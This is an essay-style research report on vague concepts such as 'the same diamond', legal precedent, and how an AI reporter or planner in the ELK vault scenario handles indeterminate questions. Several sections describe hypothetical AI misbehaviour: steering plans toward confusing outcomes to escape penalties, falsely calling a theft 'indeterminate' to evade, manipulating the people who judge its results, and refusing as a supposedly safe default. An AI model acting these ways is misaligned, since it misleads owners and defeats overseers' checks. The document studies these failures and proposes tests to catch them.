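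Whether or not Dworkin is right about contracts, "the same diamond" is a very different case. He accepts that ties are more likely in a legal system with few settled rules, and people have hardly any settled rules about diamonds that a thief has cleaved and regrown. Moral reasons don't obviously help either, at least until somebody has to decide who owns each stone or whether an insurer must pay. A court could then have good reasons for its decision, but they would not come from the meaning of "the same diamond".

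### Precedent as a procedure

Common-law courts use earlier decisions to settle later cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes following a precedent, when two cases are the same in the relevant respects, from arguing by analogy, when they are only similar. Either way, the court has to know which respects matter. Hart illustrates this with a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same, which leaves open whether the boy must use the same hand or put his hat under the seat.

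Courts reduce the problem by giving reasons. The philosopher John Horty has turned this practice into a formal model. Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, sets out to explain how earlier decisions can constrain later courts and still leave them some freedom. In outline, the model works like this:

1. The court lists the factors that favour each side.
2. It decides for one side and gives a reason, which consists of one or more of the factors that favour that side.
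3. The decision ranks this reason above all the opposing factors in the case, taken together.
4. A later court may decide as it likes, provided that its own ranking doesn't contradict the earlier ones.

A simpler version, the result model, treats *all* the factors on the winning side as the reason. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that, under this model, a new case must have the same outcome as an old one if it has at least the same factors in favour of that outcome and no additional factors against it.

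Suppose a court has to decide, in a series of cases, whether an altered diamond is still the same diamond. Two factors favour "same": there has been a diamond on the pedestal throughout (*unbroken*), and the owner agreed to the work (*consent*). Three favour "different": most of the atoms are new (*replaced*), someone acted to steal the original (*theft*), and someone has built another diamond from the old atoms (*second stone*). The court has decided two cases.

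| Case | For "same" | For "different" | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | unbroken, consent | replaced | Same | unbroken |
| Slow theft | unbroken | replaced, theft | Different | replaced and theft |

The decisions are compatible. The repair ranks *unbroken* above *replaced*, and the slow theft ranks *replaced* and *theft* together above *unbroken*. The court was free to decide the slow theft differently because it involved a new factor. Now consider four new cases:

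| New case | For "same" | For "different" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty machine replaces most of the atoms | unbroken | replaced | Same |
| A slow thief also builds a second stone | unbroken | replaced, theft, second stone | Different |
| A thief gives up after a tenth of the atoms | unbroken | theft | Open |
| A jeweller does a repair, then builds a second stone from the discarded atoms | unbroken, consent | replaced, second stone | Open |

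How much a precedent settles depends on the reason the court gave. If the court had cited *unbroken* and *consent* together in the repair case, the case of the faulty machine would still be open, because nobody consented to that. If the court had cited *theft* alone in the slow theft case, the interrupted theft would count as "different" even though nine tenths of the original atoms are still there.

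The order of decisions can matter too. Suppose the faulty machine also builds a second stone, so that *unbroken* favours calling the machine's stone the same, while *replaced* and *second stone* favour calling it different. With no earlier decision to follow, the judge would call it different because of the second stone, and would call the jeweller's stone the same because it never left the pedestal. If she hears the jeweller's case first, her decision ranks *unbroken* above *replaced* and *second stone* together, which forces her to call the machine's stone the same. If she hears the machine's case first, she can call that stone different and still call the jeweller's stone the same, but only by citing the owner's consent as well. Whether the machine's owner keeps her original diamond therefore depends on which case is heard first, much as Wilson's islanders could end up with either verdict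 about planes.

A more careful judge could have prevented this by citing both *unbroken* and *consent* in the jeweller's case. Narrow reasons make the order matter less, but they also settle fewer cases.

The term *replaced* still depends on an unstated cutoff at half the atoms. Horty and others have extended the model to quantities, so the court could use the percentage of atoms replaced directly. If it has ruled that a stone is the same at 40% and different at 80%, and nothing else varies, the first ruling covers every lower percentage and the second every higher one. Percentages in between stay open until somebody brings a case. This is a practical answer to the sorites argument, because no court has to accept that one more atom never matters. The open range has sharp boundaries, but everyone can see that they come from the cases people happened to bring.

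### Where precedent runs out

Real court decisions sometimes conflict. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, a court finds for the plaintiff in one case and for the defendant in another where the plaintiff's position was stronger. A court that follows both decisions can then have to rule for both sides in a new case. The factors in the cases can't resolve this conflict on their own, so courts use other rules, such as preferring a higher court's decision.

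A missing factor is more dangerous, because it makes an open case look settled. Suppose earlier decisions establish that a dog with sound organs and no injuries is healthy. Flint's mirrored dog meets both conditions, so the rule classifies it as healthy even though it will starve, because no one listed molecular handedness as a factor. Open texture therefore affects lists of factors as much as it affects ordinary words.

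In court, the losing side has a reason to look for a difference that the list leaves out, and the judge can then add it. A reporter that followed precedents would also need a way to raise such differences. It could apply the old decision and also mention that the dog can't digest any available food. But any new case differs from the old ones in countless ways, so the reporter would still face Flint's problem of knowing which differences matter to us.

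### Settlement by statute

Lawmakers can address an unforeseen case before anyone sues. Yang (2025) explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* that English law has traditionally divided personal property into two kinds. Things in possession are physical objects, such as diamonds. Things in action are rights that people can enforce only by going to court, such as debts. A bitcoin fits neither description, because it isn't a physical object and nobody owes its holder anything.

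The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* became law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 2 December 2025. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025), Parliament based it closely on the Commission's recommendations. Under the Act's one substantive section, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither of the traditional kinds.

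The Act leaves open whether bitcoins are property. In Horty's terms, Parliament removed one factor from the "not property" side and left courts to weigh the rest. The legal newsletter IRIS reports that the Act endorses the courts' earlier approach. Courts consider, among other things, whether third parties can identify the thing and whether someone can have exclusive control over it, according to IRIS. Solène Rowan, the responsible Law Commissioner, said in a statement quoted by the law firm SHMA that the Act would let courts develop the law to suit these assets.

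Hart described this kind of compromise, in which lawmakers fix a rule for the part they understand and leave the rest to later decisions. An expert witness can now say without qualification that a token can be property even if it doesn't fit the old categories, though it may still be unsettled whether a particular token is property.

### Collections of cases for AI

Developers often train a language model on people's ratings of its answers or, in a method called Constitutional AI, on a written list of principles. A principle such as "avoid harm" has open texture, as a statute does. *Case Repositories* (2023) therefore proposes to supplement principles with a collection of decided cases, which domain experts, members of the public and language models would build together. OpenAI funded the project through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grants.

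*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal theory, reports that members of the public judged whether new, artificially generated cases belonged in the collection, and then rated an AI's responses to them. The main argument for the approach is that people can often agree about a case when they can't agree on a principle or what it means. That is plausible, and courts with several judges rely on it. But the paper's author has since begun working with the team, so its support for the approach isn't independent.

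*Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes how people or an AI could decide a new case by retrieving similar past cases from such a collection, selecting the ones that apply, and basing a judgment on those. Selection matters because a search for the most similar case will always find one, however strange the new situation is. Horty's model can instead return "open", which is what we would want an AI to report when a concept doesn't settle the case. For that, the collection has to include factors and reasons. With only a list of verdicts, the AI, like the boy in church, would have to guess which features of each case mattered.

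A public collection could also reduce the advantage that forced labels give a human simulator. Once the labellers' conventions are written down, an honest reporter can apply them without predicting anyone's habits, and the owner can find out what "original" means in its answers. The collection wouldn't help when the labellers didn't know about the theft.

### Asking a language model what a word means

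Some American judges have considered using chatbots to settle disputes about words more quickly. In a 2024 insurance case, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and suggested that courts might use such models to help find a word's ordinary meaning. The idea has some appeal because the models were trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing.

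Brandon Waldon and three co-authors tested that reasoning in *Prompting from the bench*, which compared models' answers with people's on whether a term covers a given case. The two correlated moderately at best. The researchers conclude that this isn't good enough for criminal or civil rights cases, and that courts shouldn't treat models as authorities without rigorous evaluation. Newer models may match people better.

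Other problems would remain even with a much better match. After chatbots learn from ordinary text, developers train them further, so a chatbot's answer isn't simply a sample of how people write. Tobia's results also suggest that even a perfect summary of written usage could differ from what people say when asked about a particular object.

A single answer can also hide a disagreement. Suppose 55% of people would call the trampoline landscaping and 45% wouldn't. A chatbot that always sided with the majority would answer "yes" here and also when 99% of people agreed, so a judge couldn't tell a penumbral case from a core one. Predicting the split would be more useful, because the judge would then know that ordinary usage doesn't settle the question and could turn to the purpose of the insurance policy, to earlier decisions, or to the common rule of reading unclear policies against the insurer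 that wrote them.

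## A vault planner that avoids unclear outcomes

Unlike a judge, who has to decide whatever case comes to court, the SmartVault's planner chooses what happens to the diamond, so it can try to choose an outcome that leaves nothing unclear.

Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside because, they argue, something has already gone wrong by the time it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, by Flint and his co-authors, applied the same idea to planning. If we want a world in which nobody is burning in a volcano, an AI can aim for one in which there is plainly nobody in the volcano, without being able to classify every possible arrangement of molecules as a person or not a person.

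The claim about people needs narrowing. On any ordinary day, it is unclear whether some people are happy, or whether someone with a slight cold is healthy, even though nothing has gone wrong. A planner that required a clear yes to "Is everybody happy?" would reject every plan. The claim is more convincing when the question is whether people are alive, or whether the people on camera are real. Even then, it implies only that unclear outcomes are bad, and how often they happen depends on how the planner scores them.

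### Giving the robbers half a diamond

Suppose there is a 95% chance that robbers will attack the vault tonight. Plan A is to lock every door, which leaves a 4% chance that the robbers get in and take the diamond. Plan B uses a cleaving machine. If the robbers come, the machine splits the diamond, grows both halves back to full size and gives the robbers one of them, and they go away satisfied. If they don't come, the machine does nothing.

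For each plan, the reporter gives the probabilities of a clear yes, a clear no and an indeterminate answer to "Will my diamond be in the vault tomorrow?" Plan A gets (0.96, 0.04, 0) and plan B gets (0.05, 0, 0.95). A planner that only minimises the probability of a clear no will choose plan B, where that probability is 0. A planner that requires a clear yes with a probability of at least 0.95 will choose plan A.

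The four ways of turning Alice's three-part answer into a single number also disagree here:

| Treatment of an unclear outcome | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a no | 0.96 | 0.05 | A |
| Count it as a yes | 0.96 | 1 | B |
| Count it as half | 0.96 | 0.525 | A |
| Leave it out | 0.96 | 1 | B |

Leaving out unclear outcomes is fair for a bookmaker who can't affect the result. But a planner's actions can affect the result, so it can improve its score by turning likely losses into unclear outcomes.

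Few owners would choose plan B for themselves. If an owner values keeping the diamond at 100, losing it at 0 and the cleaved diamond at *m*, plan A is worth 96 to her and plan B 5 + 0.95*m*. She should prefer plan B only if *m* is above about 96. Counting an unclear outcome as a no sets *m* to 0, which is probably too low, since she would still have a diamond, but it gives the planner no reason to seek such outcomes.

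### What a search does to rare cases

Suppose the planner considers a million plans. A hundred of them are certain to end with an indeterminate outcome, and all the others carry at least a 1% risk of a clear loss. If the planner chose at random, it would pick one of those hundred once in 10,000 times. If it minimises the risk of a clear loss, it will pick one of them every time.

This is how indeterminate cases can become a threat rather than just noise. A planner may usually bring them about even if they are very rare among the questions people ask. A commenter under the announcement of the ELK report worried that an AI might optimise for deeply confusing worlds. An AI could do this without valuing confusion, simply because confusing outcomes escape a penalty that ordinary failures get.

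Requiring a clear yes removes that incentive, but the search then favours plans that the reporter wrongly classifies as clear. Suppose 1,000 of the million plans have a 0.95 chance of a clear yes, and the reporter mistakenly gives ten unclear plans a score close to 1. A planner that checks plans in random order and carries out the first one that passes will choose one of those ten about 1% of the time, while a planner that looks for the highest score will almost always choose one of them.

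So it helps if the planner stops at a plan that is good enough. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a real search doesn't try plans in random order, and the first plan that passes might be a strange one. Flint's mirrored dog would be such a mistake if the reporter answered "healthy" with a clear yes because every organ was working.

A person, rather than a formula, could also judge the plans. According to an answer under the forum question *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose, with ELK supplying facts that the AI knows and the people don't. An owner who learned about the cleaving machine could simply dislike plan B. But training would still push the AI towards whatever people approve of. If people tended to give confusing outcomes the benefit of the doubt, the AI would learn to propose more plans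 that lead to them.

### Burritos and narrow concepts

Another approach is to make the AI's concepts narrow from the start. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and 4, 14 and 28 aren't. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", but it also covers −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. "Just 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it is a list rather than a simple rule, and it excludes every new case.

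A conservative concept is a simple one that covers as little as possible. Arbital's main example is an AI that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five good burritos and five counterexamples. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might allow a burrito full of botulinum toxin, because none of the counterexamples was poisoned. If somebody adds one with botulinum toxin, the rule might still allow ricin, and after that a radioactive isotope of iodine. With a conservative concept, people don't have to think of every poison, because none of the five good burritos was poisonous and a narrow rule stays close to them.

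For the vault, this would mean counting the diamond as safe only in situations much like past ones where it was clearly safe. Arbital stresses that the concept should cover the causes of what the sensors show, not the images, since a poisoned burrito can look like a safe one. The plans can be conservative too, since an AI that buys ingredients and cooks them is less likely to produce something strange than one that assembles a burrito with nanomachines. If the strange plan is better in other respects, the AI can flag the unusual step and let a person check it. Plan B would probably fail both tests, because nobody has ever protected a diamond by cleaving it.

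Machine learning researchers have studied a more exact version called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol and asks a person. This resembles the supervaluationist's rule of asserting only what is true on every precisification, except that the hypotheses may disagree because the learner lacks information rather than because the word is vague. A person can supply the missing information with one more label, but resolving vagueness requires a decision about the word.

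KWIK learning's guarantees hold only if the right hypothesis is on the list. Researchers know efficient algorithms only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite lists. A short list would probably leave out molecular handedness.

One commenter on Arbital doubted that conservative concepts need separate work. If an AI can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", and people reward it for burritos, it can earn the reward by making things that are definitely burritos. Someone replied by asking whether this assumes a rating machine that nobody can tamper with and that detects even poisons its builders had never heard of. It seems to me that the argument does assume this in the case of the vault, because having the concept "definitely safe" doesn't help if the AI can score just as well with a fake.

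Another comment on Arbital distinguishes using a conservative concept from maximizing probability. An AI that makes whatever it considers most likely to be a burrito may produce something extreme that no one has ever eaten, while an AI with a narrow concept of a burrito would make a fairly ordinary one. According to the comment, the two approaches might give the same result if the AI considered enough hypotheses and tried to satisfy all of them.

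Arbital itself warns that a powerful search may find something dangerous even inside the narrow region. One proposed fix is to treat an outcome as unusual if it is the only one in the region with some special property that the search was looking for. But being planned by the AI is itself a special property, so this rule might flag everything.

### How exact the concepts must be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, suggests a way to reduce this pressure. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AIs with strange motives will be catastrophic. Carlsmith accepts that an AI that optimises the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values will produce something roughly worthless to us. But he thinks we should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse dangerous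 actions, and that these refusals can tolerate more error because they only have to work on the dangerous options the AI actually meets. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no person would but can still be reliable enough to use.

A vault AI that refused to cut the diamond would never carry out plan B, even if its concept of "the same diamond" were slightly off. Carlsmith acknowledges a standard worry, known as the nearest unblocked strategy, that if the AI also wants some long-term result, it may look for the closest plan its refusals don't cover. For example, it might let the robbers take the diamond home and then build an annexe of the vault around their house. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from AIs that are smarter than people and have alien motives, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might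 work.

### Clear steps that add up

The region of clear outcomes itself has a vague edge (higher-order vagueness). A planner can deal with this by staying well inside that region. In the earlier example, the acceptable lines for "the original diamond" required 30%, 50% or 70% of the original atoms. A rule that requires at least 95% is arbitrary, but it is far enough above all three that nobody needs to know exactly where the unclear cases begin.

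The planner may still use up the whole margin. Suppose it replaces a random 5% of the diamond's atoms each year with a heavier kind of carbon, which makes the diamond easier to trace. Every year, the diamond is clearly the same stone that was there the year before. After 14 years, about 49% of the original atoms are left. After 24 years, about 29% are left, which is below even the most lenient of the three lines.

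Small risks accumulate in the same way. If the planner carries out 14 plans in a row, each with an independent 95% chance of a clear yes, the chance that all of them get a clear yes is also about 49%. The remedy for both problems is to judge the whole sequence against the starting point instead of judging each step against the last one.

That works for a diamond, which the owner wants to stay as it is, but less well for people, who are supposed to change. A planner that allowed only futures in which people clearly resembled their present selves would keep them from learning much.

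### Leaving hard questions to later people

Christiano and colleagues propose to handle this with a chain of delegates:

1. You compare the people you might become tomorrow under the AI's various plans, and choose the one you would most trust to decide for you. For this you need only narrow questions, such as whether that person has eaten and whether anyone has hurt them.
2. That person chooses a delegate in the same way, and so on. The AI predicts these choices.
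3. After many rounds, the last delegate understands enough to judge the far future. The AI chooses its action now by predicting how much this person would like it.

The AI doesn't have to predict the last delegate's opinions in detail, as long as it keeps people safe and gains influence they can use later.

The proposal avoids some of the hardest questions about identity. You would normally delegate to your future self, because you trust people who are like you, but you may choose somebody else. Alice could therefore delegate to one of her copies without deciding whether she survived the copying machine.

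It works only if keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI pursues complicated plans, and if people are content with an AI that does only the basics while they make up their minds. The delegates also have to be reasonable. If each of them makes a small mistake, the chain can lead to a terrible outcome even though every link looked fine.

Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially inevitable. People who live without AI also decide day by day what kind of person to become, relying on the same "bucket brigade". This is a good reply to the objection that the proposal creates the problem. It is less reassuring if AI makes the world change much faster, because people will then have less time to notice a mistake before the next one.

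An AI might also cheat by influencing the people who judge its results. It could raise future people to be satisfied with anything, or to use "alive" so broadly that the word clearly applies in every strange outcome. Christiano and colleagues propose having people from one possible future judge a different one, so that an AI gains nothing by manipulating the people in the future being judged. A planner that needs clear outcomes should similarly use the meanings words had before its plan began, so that it can't make an outcome clear by teaching everybody a new convention.

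Some changes are too slow for any delegate to notice. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slightly different atmosphere that gradually drives people mad. Their defence against the paperclip advert was to consult the many versions of you who might have existed instead. That defence fails here because most atmospheres would have the same effect, so most of those versions would be mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the AI favour conditions close to those that people are adapted to. The AI could do this without knowing why air matters, provided it recognised that air might matter.

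### Ventilators and doing nothing

A planner that refused every unclear outcome would have refused some good inventions. Suppose a patient in the 1950s has stopped breathing, and a planner must decide whether to use a ventilator. Without one, the three-part answer to "Will the patient be alive next week?" is (0.05, 0.95, 0). With one, it is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), where the 0.3 is the chance that the patient's heart will be beating but their brain will have stopped working.

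These figures are invented, but they show a weakness of the 0.95 rule, which rejects both options. A planner that maximised the probability of a clear yes would use the ventilator, as nearly anyone would want. But maximising also makes the planner more likely to choose plans that the reporter misjudges. A reasonable compromise is to use the threshold for routine decisions and, if no option passes, show a person the best options and their unclear outcomes. The patient's family could then knowingly accept the 30% chance. This compromise is close to Arbital's proposal to flag unusual steps.

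A planner also can't always fall back on doing nothing. If a thief is already replacing the diamond's atoms, an idle planner will let the stone become a borderline case. Christiano and colleagues reject the rule that whatever would have happened without the AI is the safest outcome, because other sophisticated agents may be manipulating people in that future. The reporter therefore has to assess doing nothing as it would any other plan.

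Franklin and colleagues think concepts break down everywhere as the world changes, so an aligned AI must be able to extend them safely. If they are right, avoiding unclear outcomes will get harder even for a planner that never does anything strange itself. It could still avoid causing such outcomes, like the cleaved diamond in plan B. But if other people build and use copying machines, the owner may one day ask it to open the vault for either of two people who both remember buying the diamond.

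## The cases compared: when to flag, refuse or pick a default

Once two people both remember buying the diamond, a planner can no longer avoid the question of which of them owns it. The reporter needs a policy for such questions, and the best policy depends on the case.

| Case | Why the answer is unclear | Would more facts help? | A nearby question with a clear answer | What depends on it | Who may settle it |
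|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, cleaved or slowly replaced | People learned to use "the same diamond" for stones that nobody had rebuilt | No | Did a thief take any of the original stone? | Ownership and insurance | The owner, or a court if there is a claim |
| Copied person | Alice's memories normally go with her body | No | Did the machine destroy the body that walked in? | Whether she should go in, and who gets her flat | Alice for her own choice, the law for her flat |
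| Chair, replaced piece by piece | Nobody has decided how much of a chair can change | No | Has it been standing there undisturbed? | Very little, unless it is a sign of wider tampering | Whoever is asking |
| Manufactured strawberry | Nobody has decided which arrangements of atoms count | Only about whether it is safe to eat | Did someone pick it from an ordinary plant? | Whether anyone eats or sells it | The person who asked for it, or a food regulator |
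| Ship and its old planks | Form and matter favour different boats | Perhaps, if John has a firm rule | Which boat contains the old planks? | Which boat Suzy and Andy borrow | John |
| Mirrored dog | Sound organs no longer go with being able to digest food | Not about the word "healthy" | Can it digest any available food? | Whether anyone can save it | Its owner |
| Patient on a ventilator | The heart can go on beating after the brain has stopped working | Sometimes, as with Jahi McMath | Has the brain permanently stopped working? | The ventilator and organ donation | Legislators and courts |
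| Vehicle in the park | The rule's authors never considered toy cars | Perhaps, if they reveal the rule's purpose | Does it have a motor? | A child's fun and other people's quiet | The council or a court |

The AI reporting on a case never appears in the last column. It may know far more than anyone else about where the atoms went, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide what John promised or what a park should allow. Who has that authority depends on who is affected. Alice can decide for herself how much she would value being copied, but who owns her flat afterwards also affects other people, so she can't decide that alone.

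Every case has a clear question close to the unclear one, though people won't always know to ask it. John can see which boat has the old planks, but the dog's owner has never heard of molecular handedness, so the reporter has to volunteer the relevant fact.

### What a flag should contain

Suppose the owner of the cleaved diamond asks, "Is my diamond in the vault?" A reporter that flags the problem might output, "That question has no settled answer." This is accurate unless epistemicists are right. But a reporter could output the same sentence to cover up an ordinary theft.

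Training can encourage this by accident. Suppose a reporter gets 1 point for a right yes or no, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.75 for a flag, whatever the question. The stone after the blackout had a 70% chance of being the original, so "yes" earns 0.7 points on average and a flag earns 0.75. The reporter will learn to flag a question that a jeweller could settle. A better scheme gives a flag 1 point if people who know what happened agree that the question is unclear, and 0 if they don't. The flag about the blackout then earns nothing, because people who know what happened can say whether the stone is the original.

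Developers also need a standard for when a flag is acceptable. A reasonable one requires the reporter to describe what happened and give two ways of applying the words that both fit ordinary usage but lead to different answers. The cleaved diamond meets this standard. If the owner counts the stone that never left the pedestal as her diamond, the answer is yes, but if she counts a diamond as gone once someone takes a substantial part of it, the answer is no. An ordinary theft doesn't meet the standard, because no established use of "my diamond" covers a piece of glass.

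Under this standard, a reporter skilled at evasion could still claim that "my diamond" means whatever is on the owner's pedestal, and people would have to judge whether anyone really uses the phrase that way. But the evasion would be easier to notice, because the reporter has to write down the strange interpretation next to the fact that the stone is glass.

### When a refusal is safe

A reporter that refuses might output, "I can't answer that." A planner that acts only on a clear yes can treat a refusal as a no. It will then reject the plan to give the robbers half the diamond, but it will also reject some good plans that the reporter can't classify.

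Treating a refusal to answer as a "no" is safe only when the plan needs a "yes" to go ahead. If the planner asks, "Will this plan hurt anyone?" and treats a refusal as a "no", it will approve exactly the plans whose effects on people are hardest to classify. The planner should therefore treat a refusal as whichever answer blocks the plan. Even that is unsafe when doing nothing is dangerous, as it was for the patient who had stopped breathing.

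A refusal to answer is very little help to people who must make a decision. A doctor who asks whether a patient is dead still has to decide whether to switch off the ventilator, and the insurer still has to decide whether to pay the diamond's owner.

The reporter could instead describe the facts without giving a verdict, as a neurologist in court can describe the patient's brain and leave the judge to apply the statute. This is much more useful than refusing to answer at all, but it amounts to flagging the question with a good explanation.

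### Defaults that people know about

A default answer to the owner's question is "Yes" or "No." She can act on it immediately, but unless she knows the convention behind it, she will take it as a fact about the vault.

Announcing the convention solves much of this problem. If the owner has agreed that a diamond counts as gone once anyone removes a substantial part of it, she learns something true about the vault from the answer "No". A doctor who calls a patient dead under state law relies on a convention in the same way.

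The convention also has to be in place before the event. A reporter that chooses afterwards can pick whichever convention produces the answer its training rewarded. If it uses one convention for the owner and another for her insurer, each may hear what they wanted to hear. Choosing the convention early prevents this, but a planner can then work around it, for instance by removing a little less than a "substantial part" each year.

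When nothing in past usage favours either answer, the better default is usually the one that leaves more options open. Counting the cleaved diamond as gone prompts the owner to investigate, and she can stop if she decides she is happy with the stone she has. Counting it as safe could make her miss the deadline for an insurance claim. For Alice's flat, the same reasoning favours treating her as alive for now, because her executor can sell the flat later but may not be able to buy it back.

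No convention will foresee every case, as the mirrored dog showed, so a default should never replace the facts.

### A combined answer

A reporter doesn't have to choose just one policy. To the owner's question about the cleaved diamond, it could output:

> A thief got into the vault on Tuesday night, cut your diamond in half and grew both halves back to full size. One stone is on the pedestal and the thief has the other, so she took part of your original diamond. Whether the stone on the pedestal is *your diamond* has no settled answer, because the two stones are equally good candidates. Under the rule you chose in March, a diamond is gone once anyone removes a substantial part of it, so by that rule the stone on the pedestal is not your diamond.

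The theft comes first because the owner needs to know about it even if she reads no further. The verdict comes last because it depends on a rule she may want to change. If she had never chosen a rule, the reporter could give the answer under each plausible one and ask what she needs the answer for. That would be better than asking what she means by "my diamond", because she may have meant nothing more precise, but she will know her purpose, such as filling in an insurance form.

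Such a long answer would be tiresome in the chair case. If nobody cares whether a partly replaced chair is the same one, the AI need only mention that someone has replaced half of it. But a planner needs numbers, so the AI should give both the three-part answer and the verdict under the convention.

### Catching a false flag

A false flag is a claim that a question is indeterminate when it has a clear answer. The simplest test is to give the reporter cases that people find clear once they know the facts. For example, testers could stage thefts and hide them from the cameras, so that they know the answer but the footage doesn't reveal it. If the reporter flags these thefts as indeterminate, it is either evading the question or bad at recognising unclear cases.

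Near-unanimous agreement among informed people is good evidence that a case is clear. Most adults would presumably call Keil's surgically altered raccoon a raccoon, so a reporter that flagged it would probably be wrong. Flagging John's boats, which divided people, is much easier to defend. Any cutoff for how much agreement makes a case clear is somewhat arbitrary, so testers should choose it before they see the reporter's answers.

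Testers would need many clear cases, because false flags can outnumber true ones even when the false-flag rate is low. Suppose one question in 1,000 is indeterminate. A reporter that flags all of those and 1% of the clear questions will produce about ten false flags for every true one. To be about 95% confident that the false-flag rate is below 1%, testers would have to try roughly 300 independent clear cases and find no false flags. They should also include some unclear cases, since a reporter that never flags would otherwise pass.

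Another test keeps the question the same and changes the facts. The reporter should flag "Did Alice survive?" when the machine made two copies of her, but not when it failed to start and she walked out unharmed. A reporter that flags both cases may just have learned from philosophy books that questions about copying machines are controversial.

This is a realistic worry. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 language models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which could be true but are absurd to assert. The models mostly identified these sentences as absurd, even after the researchers reworded them. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models' acceptance of such sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on and 40 with it off. So the models did respond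 to the situation, but their written reasoning suggested that they were applying a memorised rule about such sentences rather than working out what the speaker believed. A reporter that flags cases from memory could do well on famous puzzles and badly on a new kind of theft.

Testers can also check the reasons behind a flag. To flag the cleaved diamond, the reporter has to claim that a thief cut it and that there is now a second stone. Police could look for the second stone, and the reporter's answers to other questions should be consistent with its claim. If it flags "Is it my diamond?" but answers yes to "Has it been lying there undisturbed?", the second answer contradicts its reason for the flag.

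None of these tests works well for a reporter that evades only when people can't discover the truth. Testers can't stage thefts or check reasons that they don't understand. This is the original ELK problem, except that the reporter says "it's indeterminate" instead of "the diamond is safe".

### What developers have written down

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed standards for what AI systems may assert, before developers had published detailed rules for their chatbots. They distinguished a truthful AI, which makes only true statements, from an honest one, which makes only statements it believes. They preferred truthfulness, partly because people can check it without deciding what an AI believes. They also worried that an AI rewarded for stating a falsehood could come to believe it, and would then still be honest when stating it. Since perfect truthfulness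 is impossible, they proposed a ban on "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

For the cleaved diamond, it matters whether a standard requires truth or only forbids falsehood. Supervaluationists hold that "yes" and "no" are neither true nor false here, so the first standard excludes both answers and the second allows both. After an ordinary theft, "it's indeterminate" is plainly false, so both standards exclude it. This is a good reason to treat a flag as an assertion that can be wrong rather than a way of declining to assert anything.

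Evans and colleagues also feared that an official arbiter of truth could fall under political control or make beliefs rigid, and they advised against relying heavily on precedent. Their advice is compatible with using decided cases to settle unclear words, if those cases settle only how a reporter will use a word and never what happened in the vault.

OpenAI (2025) publishes rules for its models in its Model Spec. The 27 October 2025 version tells them to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the user means Rochester, New York, state that assumption and offer to correct it. If a user asks for the Giants' roster and nothing in the context suggests a particular sport, the model should ask which team or cover the possibilities. If a photo of a pill bottle is too blurry to read, the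 model should say it can't read the label and ask for the drug's name, rather than reply "I can't answer that" or guess ibuprofen.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This works well for indeterminacy too. An AI should flag the indeterminacy to the owner of the cleaved diamond, because she may want to call her insurer. Someone who just wants to sit on the chair doesn't need a flag.

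Other parts of the Model Spec are harder to apply. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If neither yes nor no is right, giving no answer ranks highest, unless correctly flagging the indeterminacy counts as a right answer. OpenAI also lists types of uncertainty. The closest to indeterminacy is for questions with no definitive answer "due to the nature of the world", but one of its examples is private information, which somebody does know. Under the Spec, models should also avoid putting numbers on their uncertainty unless a user or developer asks, so an overseer would have to request the three-part answer.

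OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec. The one on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could matter for the cleaved diamond, because "Where is the diamond?" assumes there is only one.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*), asks Claude to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It considers deliberately vague answers dishonest if they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and it warns against assuming that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. A reporter that flagged a theft as indeterminate to avoid upsetting the owner would break the rule on vagueness, and one that refused to answer couldn't justify the refusal just by calling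 it cautious.

Anthropic allows answers within a framework clear from the context. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. An answer under a convention the owner chose seems acceptable for the same reason. An answer under a convention she has never heard of is different, because Anthropic also forbids technically true statements that create a false impression. OpenAI similarly tells its models not to mislead by deliberately withholding facts that would materially change a user's understanding.

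Both companies present their rules as aims that their models don't always meet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and introduce tests for how well OpenAI's models follow it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

### Whether models ask, hedge or guess
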